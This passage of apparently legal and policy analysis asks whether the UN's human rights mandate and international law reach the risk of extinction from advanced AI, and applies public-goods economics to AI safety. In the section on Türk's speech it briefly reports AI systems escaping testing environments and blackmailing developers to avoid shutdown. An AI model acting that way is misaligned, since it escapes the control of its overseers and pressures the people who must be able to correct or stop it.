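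### Whether "promote" means more than encourage

The Charter's drafters chose mild wording on human rights, and some of them objected at the time. Venezuela's delegate criticised the "timidity" of promoting and encouraging human rights and preferred "the defense of human rights". Haiti's delegate regretted that human rights appeared among the UN's purposes and not its principles, where they would have committed states more firmly. Neither delegate got the change he wanted, which suggests that most delegations did not want the UN to guarantee anybody's rights.

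But the drafters also strengthened Article 55. They thought "respect" sounded passive, so they added "observance" to imply "active implementation". According to *The Drafting of the Human Rights Provisions of the UN Charter*, the conference's coordination committee heard that "observance" implied an obligation to change national laws.

UN practice has since moved well beyond encouragement, and states did not amend the Charter to allow this. In 1947 the new Commission on Human Rights concluded that it had no power to act on complaints about violations. In 1967 the Economic and Social Council allowed it to examine gross violations, and in 1970 set up a procedure for complaints. When the General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights in 1993, it gave the holder an active role in preventing violations from continuing. In 2006 it replaced the Commission with the Human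 Rights Council and told the new body to contribute to preventing violations.

Judge Spender warned in 1962 that a UN body cannot enlarge the Charter merely by repeating its own practice, and that warning applies here. But the prevention work consists of inquiries, reports and recommendations. The articles allow these on almost any reading, and it would be hard to argue that they let the UN study massacres after the fact but not warn of them.

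However, the UN's experience is in preventing violations, and an event could end all rights without violating any. An asteroid that killed everyone would violate no one's rights unless a government could have deflected it and chose not to, because rights are claims against people and institutions that could act differently. Neither an AI system nor the company that trains it has duties under the Charter. The human rights articles therefore apply to the training run through the government, which knows of the warning and can stop the work. The UN may promote better conduct without first proving that the government's inaction breaches the right to life in human rights treaties.

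### Whether a precondition of rights is a human rights matter

In July 2025 the ICJ came close to endorsing the view that the UN's human rights work covers the conditions for having rights. In an advisory opinion on climate change, the judges called environmental protection "a precondition for the enjoyment of human rights", and Martina Igini quotes them as adding that promoting those rights is a UN purpose under Article 1(3). IISD, a sustainable development research institute, reports that the Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, said the questions before the judges concerned an "existential problem".

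The law behind the Court's statement about the environment does not easily extend to human survival, although the statement itself would be, if anything, more obviously true of survival. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Climate Justice at the ICJ*, the judges examined how climate change impairs specific rights and then turned to a separate right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. The General Assembly had recognised that right in 2022, and states had been making climate treaties for decades. Advocates of AI safety have no comparable right or treaty to cite.

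The argument also has a logical gap, because something a right depends on is not always a human rights matter itself. Judges can hardly run a fair trial without electricity, but this does not make the national grid a human rights matter. The argument works only if the precondition is closely tied to the right. Survival meets that test better than almost anything else, because a person who is killed directly loses the right to life and, with it, every other right.

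Advocates may not need this chain of reasoning, because Article 55(b) also requires the UN to promote "solutions of international economic, social, health, and related problems". The death of everyone on Earth would be an international health problem in the ordinary sense of those words, and the members' pledge in Article 56 covers Article 55(b) as well.

But Article 55 also supports the other side, because paragraph (a) requires the UN to promote higher standards of living and economic progress. In 1970 the Assembly relied on Articles 55 and 56 when it called for more cooperation to bring the benefits of science and technology to all peoples. The company's government could argue that the new system will cure diseases and make poor countries richer, and that by its own estimate the danger is negligible. Article 55 gives the UN a reason to examine both claims but no rule for choosing between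 them.

### The objection that the argument proves too much

The argument that the UN has a human rights mandate over whatever ends people's enjoyment of their rights looks mistaken, because it would put every lethal danger under the UN. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and the dead cannot exercise their rights, so the mandate would seem to cover speed limits. It would also seem to cover smoking and swimming pools.

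The conclusion about speed limits is less absurd than it sounds, because the UN already works on road safety. The Economic and Social Council convened the conference that produced the Convention on Road Traffic in 1968, and the Assembly has proclaimed two decades of action for road safety. Few people consider this improper, because the UN only recommends measures and offers treaties that states may refuse. The objection would be decisive if a mandate included the power to command, but the human rights articles contain no such power.

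This objection does more damage to the claim that the UN *must* act. The UN cannot have a duty to work on every danger that kills people, so advocates need to explain why this one comes first. They usually cite its scale, since the expected deaths in the training-run case equal about 67 years of road deaths. They also cite its irreversibility. Most human rights law relies on remedies that require survivors, such as freeing a prisoner, compensating a family or changing a law. These remedies can come late, as when Namibia became independent in 1990, nineteen years after the Court's opinion, but none would be possible after extinction.

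Both points are strong moral reasons to make preventing extinction one of the highest priorities. They are weaker as legal arguments, because Article 55 does not rank dangers by expected deaths or by whether the damage can be repaired. A lawyer who wanted to add a threshold based on either criterion would have to define it and find some basis for it in the Charter.

The better legal reply is that no state can protect its people from advanced AI on its own. Kenya can build safer roads whatever other countries do, but it cannot protect Kenyans from an AI system that a foreign company trains abroad. This distinction has a basis in Articles 1(3) and 55(b), which refer to "international" problems. It would exclude most domestic hazards, such as unsafe swimming pools, but include pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. It therefore shows that training such an AI system is a proper subject for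 the UN, but not that the UN must deal with it before those other risks.

Some people fear that stretching human rights to cover every grave danger will weaken the term. They have a practical point, because the UN's human rights bodies are already short of money. In September 2026 the High Commissioner warned that chronic underfunding and a cash shortage were endangering the expert committees that monitor the human rights treaties. A new mandate on extinction without new money would take staff away from work for prisoners and refugees.

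### The objection that rights belong to individuals

The Universal Declaration gives rights to "everyone", meaning each person. Humanity as a whole cannot vote, go to prison or bring a complaint. Many writers on existential risk believe extinction is a wrong done to humanity. If they are right, human rights law may not cover it.

International law does recognise that groups can have rights and suffer injuries. Peoples have a right to self-determination, and in the Namibia opinion the judges wrote that "the injured entity is a people". The Genocide Convention of 1948 protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. Neither example shows that humanity as a whole has such rights. A people can claim its rights against other states and rulers, but there is nobody outside humanity for it to claim against. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy the group, which the company in the training-run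 case does not have.

Advocates can rely on the rights of individuals instead of treating humanity as a rights-holder. An AI system that killed everyone would kill eight billion people, each with a right to life. Article 55 calls for respect for the rights of "all", so the UN can take an interest in preventing those deaths.

This reply implies that extinction is very bad because of the number of people it kills, and that a disaster that spared a few thousand people would be almost as bad. But writers on existential risk generally think extinction is much worse, because it also ends everything that later generations might have done. The human rights articles cover this extra loss only if people who do not yet exist also have claims.

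On the other hand, the Charter's human rights articles fit one kind of existential catastrophe particularly well. A regime that used AI to suppress all opposition permanently could destroy humanity's prospects without killing most people. The people living under it would have lost their freedom of speech, their privacy and their vote. Those losses would be a human rights matter even without the argument that survival is a precondition for having rights.

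### Türk's call for red lines

According to the UN's transcript (Türk 2026, *HRC63*), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that he agreed with people inside the industry who fear that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He added that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off.

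Türk wanted "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI. At a minimum, he said, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should agree on red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross. He also called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He promised to write to AI companies urging them to reduce the risks within their control.

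This was a change of emphasis. *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Türk's main message at a summit in India in February was that inequity, bias and discrimination were the biggest human rights risk from AI. In September he still raised those concerns, along with AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment, but he now placed existential risk among the "threats to our rights". The argument for a mandate depends on this connection between existential risk and human rights.

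He asserted the connection in his speech without arguing for it. In the passage on AI, he cited no article of the Charter and did not explain how a risk to humanity becomes a human rights matter.

Türk's call for red lines is not legally binding. The Assembly created his post by resolution, and the companies are free to ignore his letters. Even if the Human Rights Council had adopted his red lines word for word, they would have been only a recommendation. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) makes the same point about the Council and suggests that his office can instead name the companies. The article reports that he did so, but the transcript doesn't name any company, and Citizen Digital (2026) also reports that he named none of the men who he said held almost unlimited power over AI.

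The speech is some evidence of how the UN understands its own task. If a government objected that existential risk lies outside the human rights mandate, the Council could answer that the official responsible for the mandate treats the risk as part of it. A resolution with broad support would be much stronger evidence, because states made the Charter and their agreement counts for more in interpreting it than an official's opinion. The Council already has the legal power to adopt such a resolution and to appoint an independent expert to study the question.

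To make red lines binding, states would have to put them in a treaty, or the Security Council would have to impose them. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. When Türk spoke, less than four months before that deadline, governments had not agreed. His position with the states that matter most was also weak, because he had won his second term in July against opposition from Moscow and Washington, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

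## Whether states must act on an uncertain risk of extinction

Even without agreed red lines, governments have duties under the treaties they have joined and under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law. If those duties cover a disputed risk of extinction, governments are already obliged to control advanced AI. The UN could then help them comply and report on those that do not, without having to create a new obligation.

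Lawyers have looked for an obligation to act on an uncertain risk of extinction in a state's duty to individuals under the right to life and in its duty to other states to prevent serious harm across borders. Both duties require due diligence, which means the state must take the measures reasonably available to it but does not have to guarantee the result.

### The right to life and the duty to protect it

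Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, recognizes every human being's inherent right to life, requires the law to protect that right, and prohibits arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. More than 170 states, including the United States, have joined the Covenant. China, one of the two leading AI countries, signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the treaty does not bind China.

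The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of eighteen independent experts that monitors the Covenant, adopted its current reading of Article 6 in 2018 in *General comment No. 36*. Under this reading, a state must not only refrain from killing people but also pass laws and take other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. However, it need only take reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on it.

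The government in the training-run case therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that the company is private. The committee expects states to supervise private hospitals and transport companies continuously, and it would be odd to exempt a company whose product might kill everyone.

The committee also said that a state must ensure that activities on its territory, including those of companies based there, respect the right to life of people abroad if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably expands the usual test of whether the state has power or effective control over the person, as it does over a prisoner. The United States has long denied that the Covenant applies outside a state's territory.

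This dispute matters less for extinction than for most cross-border dangers, because an AI system that killed everyone would also kill a government's own citizens. The government must protect them on any reading of the Covenant, and the measures that protected them from extinction would also protect everyone else.

States have no legal obligation to accept the committee's interpretation. The UN press release, reproduced by the drug-policy network IDPC as *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment* (2018), describes the comment as "legal guidance", although the committee's chair, Yuval Shany, called it authoritative. The ICJ said in 2010 that it gives the committee's interpretations great weight. A government may disagree with them but should expect to have to explain why.

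The committee did not discuss AI systems that escape human control. Its closest comment was on autonomous weapons, which it thought states should not develop and put into operation unless their use is shown to conform with the right to life. The committee therefore accepts that this right can restrict a technology before it has hurt anyone. But that reasoning may not extend to the company's system, which, unlike a weapon, is not made to kill.

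### The argument that states must already regulate AI

The most developed case for an existing duty to act combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle's best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, refers to "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

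*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution began in environmental law but has become a general principle of international law. States have written it into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology. World trade rules let a government provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence of danger is insufficient, and a European Union court has treated precaution as a general principle of EU law. The paper also argues that environmental law was always partly about protecting people. The Rio Declaration, for example, places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

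The paper then argues that AI meets the principle's threshold. Scientists disagree about whether AI poses an existential threat, but many leading experts fear that it does, and extinction would be irreversible. The paper compares this to the position of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the science was less settled than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said his allies could not wait for conclusive proof, because "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

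The argument that precaution can require action, and not merely excuse it, rests mainly on a 2011 opinion about deep-sea mining by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that sponsors a mining company fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of danger.

Druzin and colleagues invoke the right to life partly because human rights law already has courts and monitoring bodies, whereas it might be hard to find an international court with jurisdiction over a state that ignored the precautionary principle. They concede that human rights law places no direct obligations on companies, so they rely on the state's duty to protect people. This duty also covers threats without a human attacker. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for failing to protect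 the people of a mountain town from mudslides. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state would likewise have to protect people from a rogue AI system.

The paper takes the content of the duty from the same line of cases. A state would have to assess the risks of AI development continually and set up a legal framework to license, secure and supervise it. It would also have to make developers take practical safety measures, and investigate and prosecute those responsible if a disaster short of extinction occurred. The paper leaves the design of the rules to others. It favours requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, but acknowledges that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill, the ICJ declined to read such a reversal into a river treaty.

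The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that regulating AI for existential risk would sacrifice certain and substantial benefits to prevent a speculative harm. The three lawyers answer that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and does not require governments to weigh that safety against profits. They add that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

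This answer only partly succeeds. The Human Rights Committee's limit on disproportionate burdens still requires some weighing of benefits against risk, and some of those benefits are not profits. If the company's system might cure a common cancer, people's right to life gives the government a reason to allow the training as well as a reason to stop it.

### Whether precaution binds states outside environmental law

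Silja Voeneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg, considered much the same argument ten years earlier and did not accept its first step. In *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights* (2015), a plan for a book, she wrote that precaution binds states only in specific areas of environmental law. Her examples were a 1991 protocol on protecting Antarctica and a 2000 protocol on genetically modified organisms, which the United States has not joined. She did not think precaution was a general principle that would require states to reduce existential risks.

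Voeneky's argument is stronger on this point. Druzin and colleagues cite much of the legal authority against their position in their own footnotes. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body wrote that the precautionary principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". One of the organisation's panels found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst believes that precaution can oblige states to act, but he too confines it to the environment. The treaties on chemicals and biotechnology show only that states have accepted precaution in those fields, and no comparable treaty applies it to AI.

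Trade law supports a weaker principle, which allows governments to act as a precaution but does not require them to. The appeals body has held that a government may base a health measure on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. If the government in the training-run case banned the training and another country challenged the ban as a trade barrier, the scientists' 1% estimate would help the government defend the ban even if most experts disagreed.

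Voeneky looked for the duty in human rights instead. States have a duty to protect life and health, and may proportionately limit researchers' right to freedom of research to do so. She questioned whether this duty requires a state to assess and regulate low-probability risks when there is no concrete danger yet. In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) asked more broadly whether binding human rights could be a foundation for governing such risks, and observed that the debate had so far neglected human rights.

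She also preferred human rights because, in her 2015 plan, she worried that without them cost-benefit reasoning would become the main or only basis for new rules on technology. Human rights already bind most states, and courts can apply them.

### How uncertain a threat to life may be

Both approaches depend on how probable and specific a threat must be before the right to life requires a state to act. The case law does not set a single threshold.

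In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the family. It found that they did not, so there was no breach. A disputed 1% chance of extinction would probably fail this test, since it is hard to call such a risk immediate.

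Druzin and colleagues reply that the test was designed for threats to particular people and that courts hold governments to a stricter standard for dangerous activities. Their best example is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Experts had warned the authorities that methane might explode at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul. The authorities did little, and two years later an explosion killed 39 people. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. As in the training-run case, officials had an expert warning and let a hazardous activity continue. But experts agreed that methane can explode, whereas AI experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

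Another of their examples is weaker than they suggest. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) as evidence that a threat need not be imminent, because the Human Rights Committee considered a danger 10 to 15 years away to people on low-lying islands in the Torres Strait. The committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home, family and culture, but it found no violation of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them.

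One court has dealt directly with a feared extinction, in a case that Voeneky cites. A German woman believed that experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. She argued that the German state's duty to protect life required it to oppose the experiments. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint in 2010. In its view, she still had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the disaster, however large the disaster she feared.

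This rule is sensible, because without it anyone could stop any project by imagining a terrible enough outcome. The warnings about AI would probably satisfy it, because they rest partly on the tests and the real incident that the UN's scientific panel reported. CERN's critics had no comparable observations, and physicists had published reasons to think the experiments were safe.

A legal claim must be brought by someone entitled to bring it. In 1993 the Human Rights Committee rejected a complaint from more than 6,500 people in the Netherlands about plans to station nuclear cruise missiles there. The committee held that they were not victims, because the plans had not violated their right to life or put it under imminent threat. That decision is a serious obstacle to the litigation that Druzin and colleagues hope for. But it is old, and the European Court of Human Rights has since partly avoided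 the problem. In 2024 it let an association of older Swiss women sue over climate policy, although it held that the individual women could not. Neither the United States nor China allows individuals to bring complaints against it to the committee.

### What the ICJ held about climate change

The fullest recent account of due diligence and precaution is the International Court of Justice's unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*. Foster explains in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (2025) that advisory opinions often clarify rules that bind states, and that a state that leaves the climate treaties remains bound by customary law.

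The central customary rule is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It goes back to a 1941 arbitration over a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged property in the United States. The arbitrators required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. In its 2025 opinion, however, the ICJ held that the duty applies where there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred.

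Whether a risk is serious enough depends on its probability and severity together, and the more probable and severe the harm, the more a state must do. The judges also explained that due diligence requires a state to regulate private operators, enforce the rules, and actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger. It must assess the risks of major projects before they begin, and sometimes notify and consult other states. States with more money and expertise have to do more.

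The International Court of Justice called precaution a guiding principle for interpreting other rules and, where it applies, a guide to how much care due diligence requires. It did not treat precaution as a separate obligation, but a state still fails in its duty to prevent environmental harm if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", because the judges adopted the reasoning of the deep-sea mining opinion.

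The judges set a "stringent" standard of diligence for climate change because the risk was "indisputably established", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had laid out the science, and every state both contributed to the danger and suffered from it.

According to the opinion, states also have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. They need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action. Under human rights law, they must take the measures needed to protect the climate, which may include regulating companies. The judges declined to decide when a state owes human rights duties to people abroad.

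### How much of the climate opinion applies to AI

The customary duty that the judges described concerns harm to the environment, and an AI system might kill people without harming anything else, for example by using an engineered virus that infected only humans. In 1996 the ICJ described the environment as including "the very health of human beings", but classifying every mass killing as environmental damage would be hard to justify.

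Advocates have a better basis in the older rule from which the environmental duty developed, which is not limited to the environment. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines, and Albania had to pay compensation because it gave no warning. However, the mines certainly existed, whereas the government in the training-run case knows only that some scientists fear a disaster.

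In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. These cover harm to people as well as to the environment, and they expressly include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A training run with a small chance of causing extinction fits that description almost exactly. But the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, a condition added to exclude matters such as monetary policy. A government might argue that training software is more like setting monetary policy than running a chemical plant. The argument would be weak if the software could take over laboratories or weapons, but no court has ruled on it. States have not turned the articles into a treaty, although the ICJ cites the commission's commentary on them.

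A larger difference is that the science of AI risk is less settled. The IPCC has spent decades narrowing the uncertainty about climate change, whereas the UN's AI panel has not yet put a probability on losing control of AI. The judges tied the stringent standard to established science, so a lawyer cannot simply apply it to AI. The judges also told states to consider severity and probability together, so one could reasonably argue that the severity of extinction makes up for the uncertainty. But they gave no formula for weighing the two, and they did not endorse multiplying a small probability by eight billion deaths.

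AI also lacks a framework treaty. On climate change, treaties define much of what due diligence requires, because they set a temperature goal and require national plans that other states can examine. No treaty specifies how safe an AI system must be before a company may train it. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. Two governments could therefore both claim to be diligent even if one licensed every large training run and the other only asked companies to be careful.

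The absence of measured harm is a smaller problem, because the duty to prevent arises from risk alone.

In one respect, the law fits AI better than climate change. Greenhouse gases come from billions of sources in every country, and the judges had to explain at length how a state could be responsible for its share. A training run is one planned project by one company under one government. It resembles the pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the case in which the ICJ held in 2010 that a state must assess a project's likely effects across the border before it goes ahead. If the duty to prevent harm covers AI at all, this requirement is the easiest part to apply, because a government can investigate a risk without agreement on how probable it is.

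### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Several recent texts protect future generations, but most do not bind states.

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice described intergenerational equity as the idea that present generations are "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions. The Court treated it as a guide to interpreting existing rules. States must give due regard to future generations when they carry out their obligations, but the idea creates no new obligations. The UN Human Rights Committee likewise wrote that climate change threatens the ability of future generations to enjoy the right to life, without saying that they hold that right today.

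The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations go much further. A group of legal and human rights experts adopted them in 2023, arguing that human rights law has no time limit and so protects people who will live later. Where harm might be irreversible or catastrophic, the principles would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue the activity. Governments did not negotiate or adopt the principles. Their own text, the Declaration on Future Generations of September 2024, is more cautious and refers mainly to the needs and interests of future generations, not their rights.

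| Text or rule | Who made it | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 of the Covenant (1966) | States, by treaty | Yes, those that have joined |
| General Comment 36 (2018) | Independent experts | No, but courts give it weight |
| Duty to prevent significant environmental harm | States, through custom | Yes, all of them |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Governments at a UN conference | No, though some treaties repeat its rule on precaution |
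| ICJ climate opinion (2025) | Judges | No, but it interprets rules that do |
| Maastricht Principles (2023) | Independent experts | No |
| Declaration on Future Generations (2024) | The General Assembly | No |

Even if the Maastricht Principles were binding, their protection of future generations would not cover extinction. Like the declaration, they define future generations as people who do not yet exist but will inherit the Earth. This definition works for climate change, because people will be alive in 2150 and a hotter planet will harm them. But if the training run killed everyone, nobody would inherit the Earth, so the government would not have violated any future person's rights.

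The idea of trusteeship avoids this problem, because a trustee can fail in a duty to hand something on even if no one is left to receive it. UNESCO's member states came close to stating such a duty in a 1997 declaration, which provides that present generations should strive to ensure that humankind continues, but it does not bind states either. For now, the law protects against extinction almost entirely through the rights of people already alive. This may be enough in practice, because any measure that keeps them alive also lets later generations exist.

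### What the government must do about the training run

If the government has joined the Covenant, it probably breaches its duty to protect life by dismissing the scientists' warning without examining it. It need not accept the 1% estimate, but it can hardly call the threat unforeseeable after scientists have warned of it. The right to life already covers reasonably foreseeable threats from private companies, so the breach does not depend on precaution being a general principle of law. Investigating a threat is also about the least burdensome measure a government can take.

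At a minimum, the government should obtain the company's safety evidence and have independent experts test it before the training starts. If it has no legal power to demand the evidence, its duty to protect life by law gives it a reason to create that power. It should probably also tell other governments what it finds, but this depends on the less certain claim that the duty to prevent cross-border harm extends to AI.

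Whether the government must stop the training depends on what the experts conclude. If they agree that the risk is about 1% and that no safeguard would reduce it much, a government that let the training proceed could not plausibly claim to have taken reasonable measures. Nuclear regulators commonly aim to keep the chance of severe reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per year, and such an accident would not come close to killing everyone. The government would be accepting a risk at least a hundred times higher, with the lives of its whole population at stake. If some experts instead put the risk at 1% and others put it near zero, existing law probably leaves the government free to let the training proceed under supervision. No court has yet held that a disputed risk of this size obliges a state to ban an activity.

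China would have a further defence, since it has not ratified the Covenant. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. Few lawyers would dispute that the ban on arbitrary killing is customary law, but it is less clear that custom includes all the protective duties the committee has drawn from the treaty.

These duties do not bind the UN, but UN bodies could ask states how they are meeting them. The Human Rights Committee, which periodically reviews each state party to the Covenant, could ask the government how it had assessed the risk. The General Assembly could call on all members to publish such assessments. To the extent that states owe these duties to each other, the duties would also answer the objection that the training is a purely domestic matter.

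National courts might enforce the duties more effectively. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order for the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life. The judges could draw on widely accepted climate science and international targets, which a court hearing a case about AI would lack. An American court would be unlikely to issue a similar order, because the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on the understanding that private persons could not enforce it directly in court.

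Another state could bring a claim at the ICJ if the court had jurisdiction, but even a successful claim might not stop the training. In the pulp mill case, the judges found that Uruguay had broken its treaty obligations to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising the mill. They held that this finding was itself a sufficient remedy, and the mill continued to operate.

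## Whether preventing extinction is a global public good, and what follows in law

A government can meet all its legal duties and still do less than the world needs, because it mostly counts the benefits to its own people. Economists treat this as a public goods problem. Advocates of a UN role use this idea to argue that preventing extinction should be the UN's job as well as each government's.

### What the term means

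In economics, a public good is a benefit that nobody can use up or withhold from others. In the first chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of a meteor shower, which one person can watch without spoiling the view for anyone else. A public good is global if it benefits every country, including those that do not pay for it.

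Preventing human extinction fits this definition almost perfectly. If someone stops an AI system that would have killed everyone, people in Peru survive whether or not Peru helped, and their survival takes nothing from people in Japan. Preventing an existential catastrophe in which a regime uses AI to rule the world permanently fits it less well, because people who expect to run that regime would not see its prevention as a benefit.

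The global commons are areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, usually the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space. Unlike a public good, a commons contains resources that people can use up, since a fish that one fleet catches is gone for every other fleet. Barkin and Rashchupkina (2017), in *Public Goods, Common Pool Resources, and International Law*, object that writers apply "public good" to anything that requires cooperation, although many of these problems concern resources that can run out and need different legal arrangements. The law of the commons would not help with the training run, because the company's data centre is on a state's territory.

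"Common concern of humankind" is a legal term for a problem that needs the cooperation of all states. The General Assembly first used it in a 1988 resolution on climate change. Sánchez Castillo (2020), in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*, found that treaties applied it to four subjects: climate change, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and intangible cultural heritage. Extinction risk from AI was not among them.

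Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of calling something a "common concern". The International Law Commission dropped the phrase from its draft guidelines on the atmosphere in 2015 because members thought its legal consequences were unclear. The Commission restored it in *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021), but explained in the commentary that the phrase does not by itself create rights or obligations. Sánchez Castillo reports that the legal scholar Dinah Shelton goes further, arguing that a common concern no longer falls under a state's exclusive jurisdiction.

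If Shelton is right, the Assembly could weaken the objection from domestic jurisdiction by declaring extinction risk from AI a common concern. The declaration would not give the UN any new power over the company, but it might help start negotiations. Less than four years after the 1988 resolution, states adopted a climate convention that repeats the phrase in its first paragraph.

### Why states pay too little

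Suppose a safety measure costs 20 units and is worth 1 unit to each of the UN's 193 members. The total benefit is 193 units, almost ten times the cost. But a state that paid for the measure alone would lose 19 units, so no state would do so.

If all 193 states shared the cost equally, each would pay about 0.10 and have a net gain of about 0.90. But a state that refuses to pay still gets the full benefit, and its refusal barely raises the others' shares. States could keep dropping out until only 21 were contributing, each paying 0.95 for a benefit of 1. If two more dropped out, the remaining 19 would each lose by paying.

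Barrett is fairly optimistic about cases like this. He thinks states will probably provide an all-or-nothing measure if its total benefit exceeds its cost and they can coordinate their contributions. European governments did so when they agreed in 1953 to build CERN together.

Underinvestment is a bigger problem when states can choose how much to do. If an extra safety measure would benefit each of 193 states by 1 unit, a state acting alone would buy it only if it cost less than 1, even though the world would gain from it at any cost below 193.

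In reality the benefits are not equal. If they were proportional to the size of each economy, the United States would receive about a quarter of the 193 units, or 48, and would gain even if it paid the whole 20 itself. A real 1% risk of extinction would mean about 3.4 million expected American deaths. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that rate, removing the risk would be worth about $45 trillion to the United States, more than its economy produces in a year.

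So free-riding is probably not the main reason the government in the training-run case fails to act. If it believed the scientists, it would have ample selfish reasons to stop the company, but it doesn't believe them and expects to benefit from the new system. Public goods theory is better at explaining why governments that accept the danger may still spend too little on reducing it, especially when part of the danger comes from other countries.

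### Whose effort decides the outcome

Barrett also sorts public goods by how countries' efforts combine. With greenhouse gases, only the total matters, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. In developing a vaccine, the best single effort can be enough. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and people all over the world now use them. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, since one country that fails to eliminate it can reinfect the others.

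States have strong reasons to supply a good that needs only one successful effort. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an essay in Resources, gives the example of an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly cause human extinction. Deflecting it would take a single best effort, and according to the essay, states would surely find the money.

Research on controlling AI partly resembles this case, because one laboratory could discover a reliable method and publish it. But every developer would then have to use the method, even if it made training slower or more expensive, so safety would depend heavily on the least careful developer.

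Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each could cut its own risk to 0.2%. The total risk is 1 minus the product of the developers' chances of avoiding a catastrophe.

| Developers that cut their risk | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| Four | 1 − (0.998⁴ × 0.98) | 2.8% |
| All five | 1 − 0.998⁵ | 1.0% |

When four developers cut their risk, they remove about 70% of the original total, but the fifth is responsible for most of what remains. Even if the four eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 2%. AI safety in this example is therefore a good that depends partly on the weakest participant and partly on total effort.

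The calculation also assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed safety method, they would tend to fail together, and the total could be much closer to 2% than to 9.6%. Competition could increase the risk, because if four developers slowed down, customers and investors might move to the fifth, which could then train larger systems. Barrett describes a similar effect with pollution, where cuts in some countries push polluting industries into others.

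Smallpox eradication shows that states can solve a weakest-participant problem. According to figures Barrett cites, eradication cost about $100 million more than continuing to control the disease, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed, partly because it barely had enough money.

Smallpox eradication had one advantage that AI safety lacks. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. An AI developer whose rivals have all held back has the opposite incentive, since it may gain a large lead by continuing. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, where states have to agree on what not to do, and an agreement to halt dangerous training runs falls into that category.

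### How the idea reached the UN

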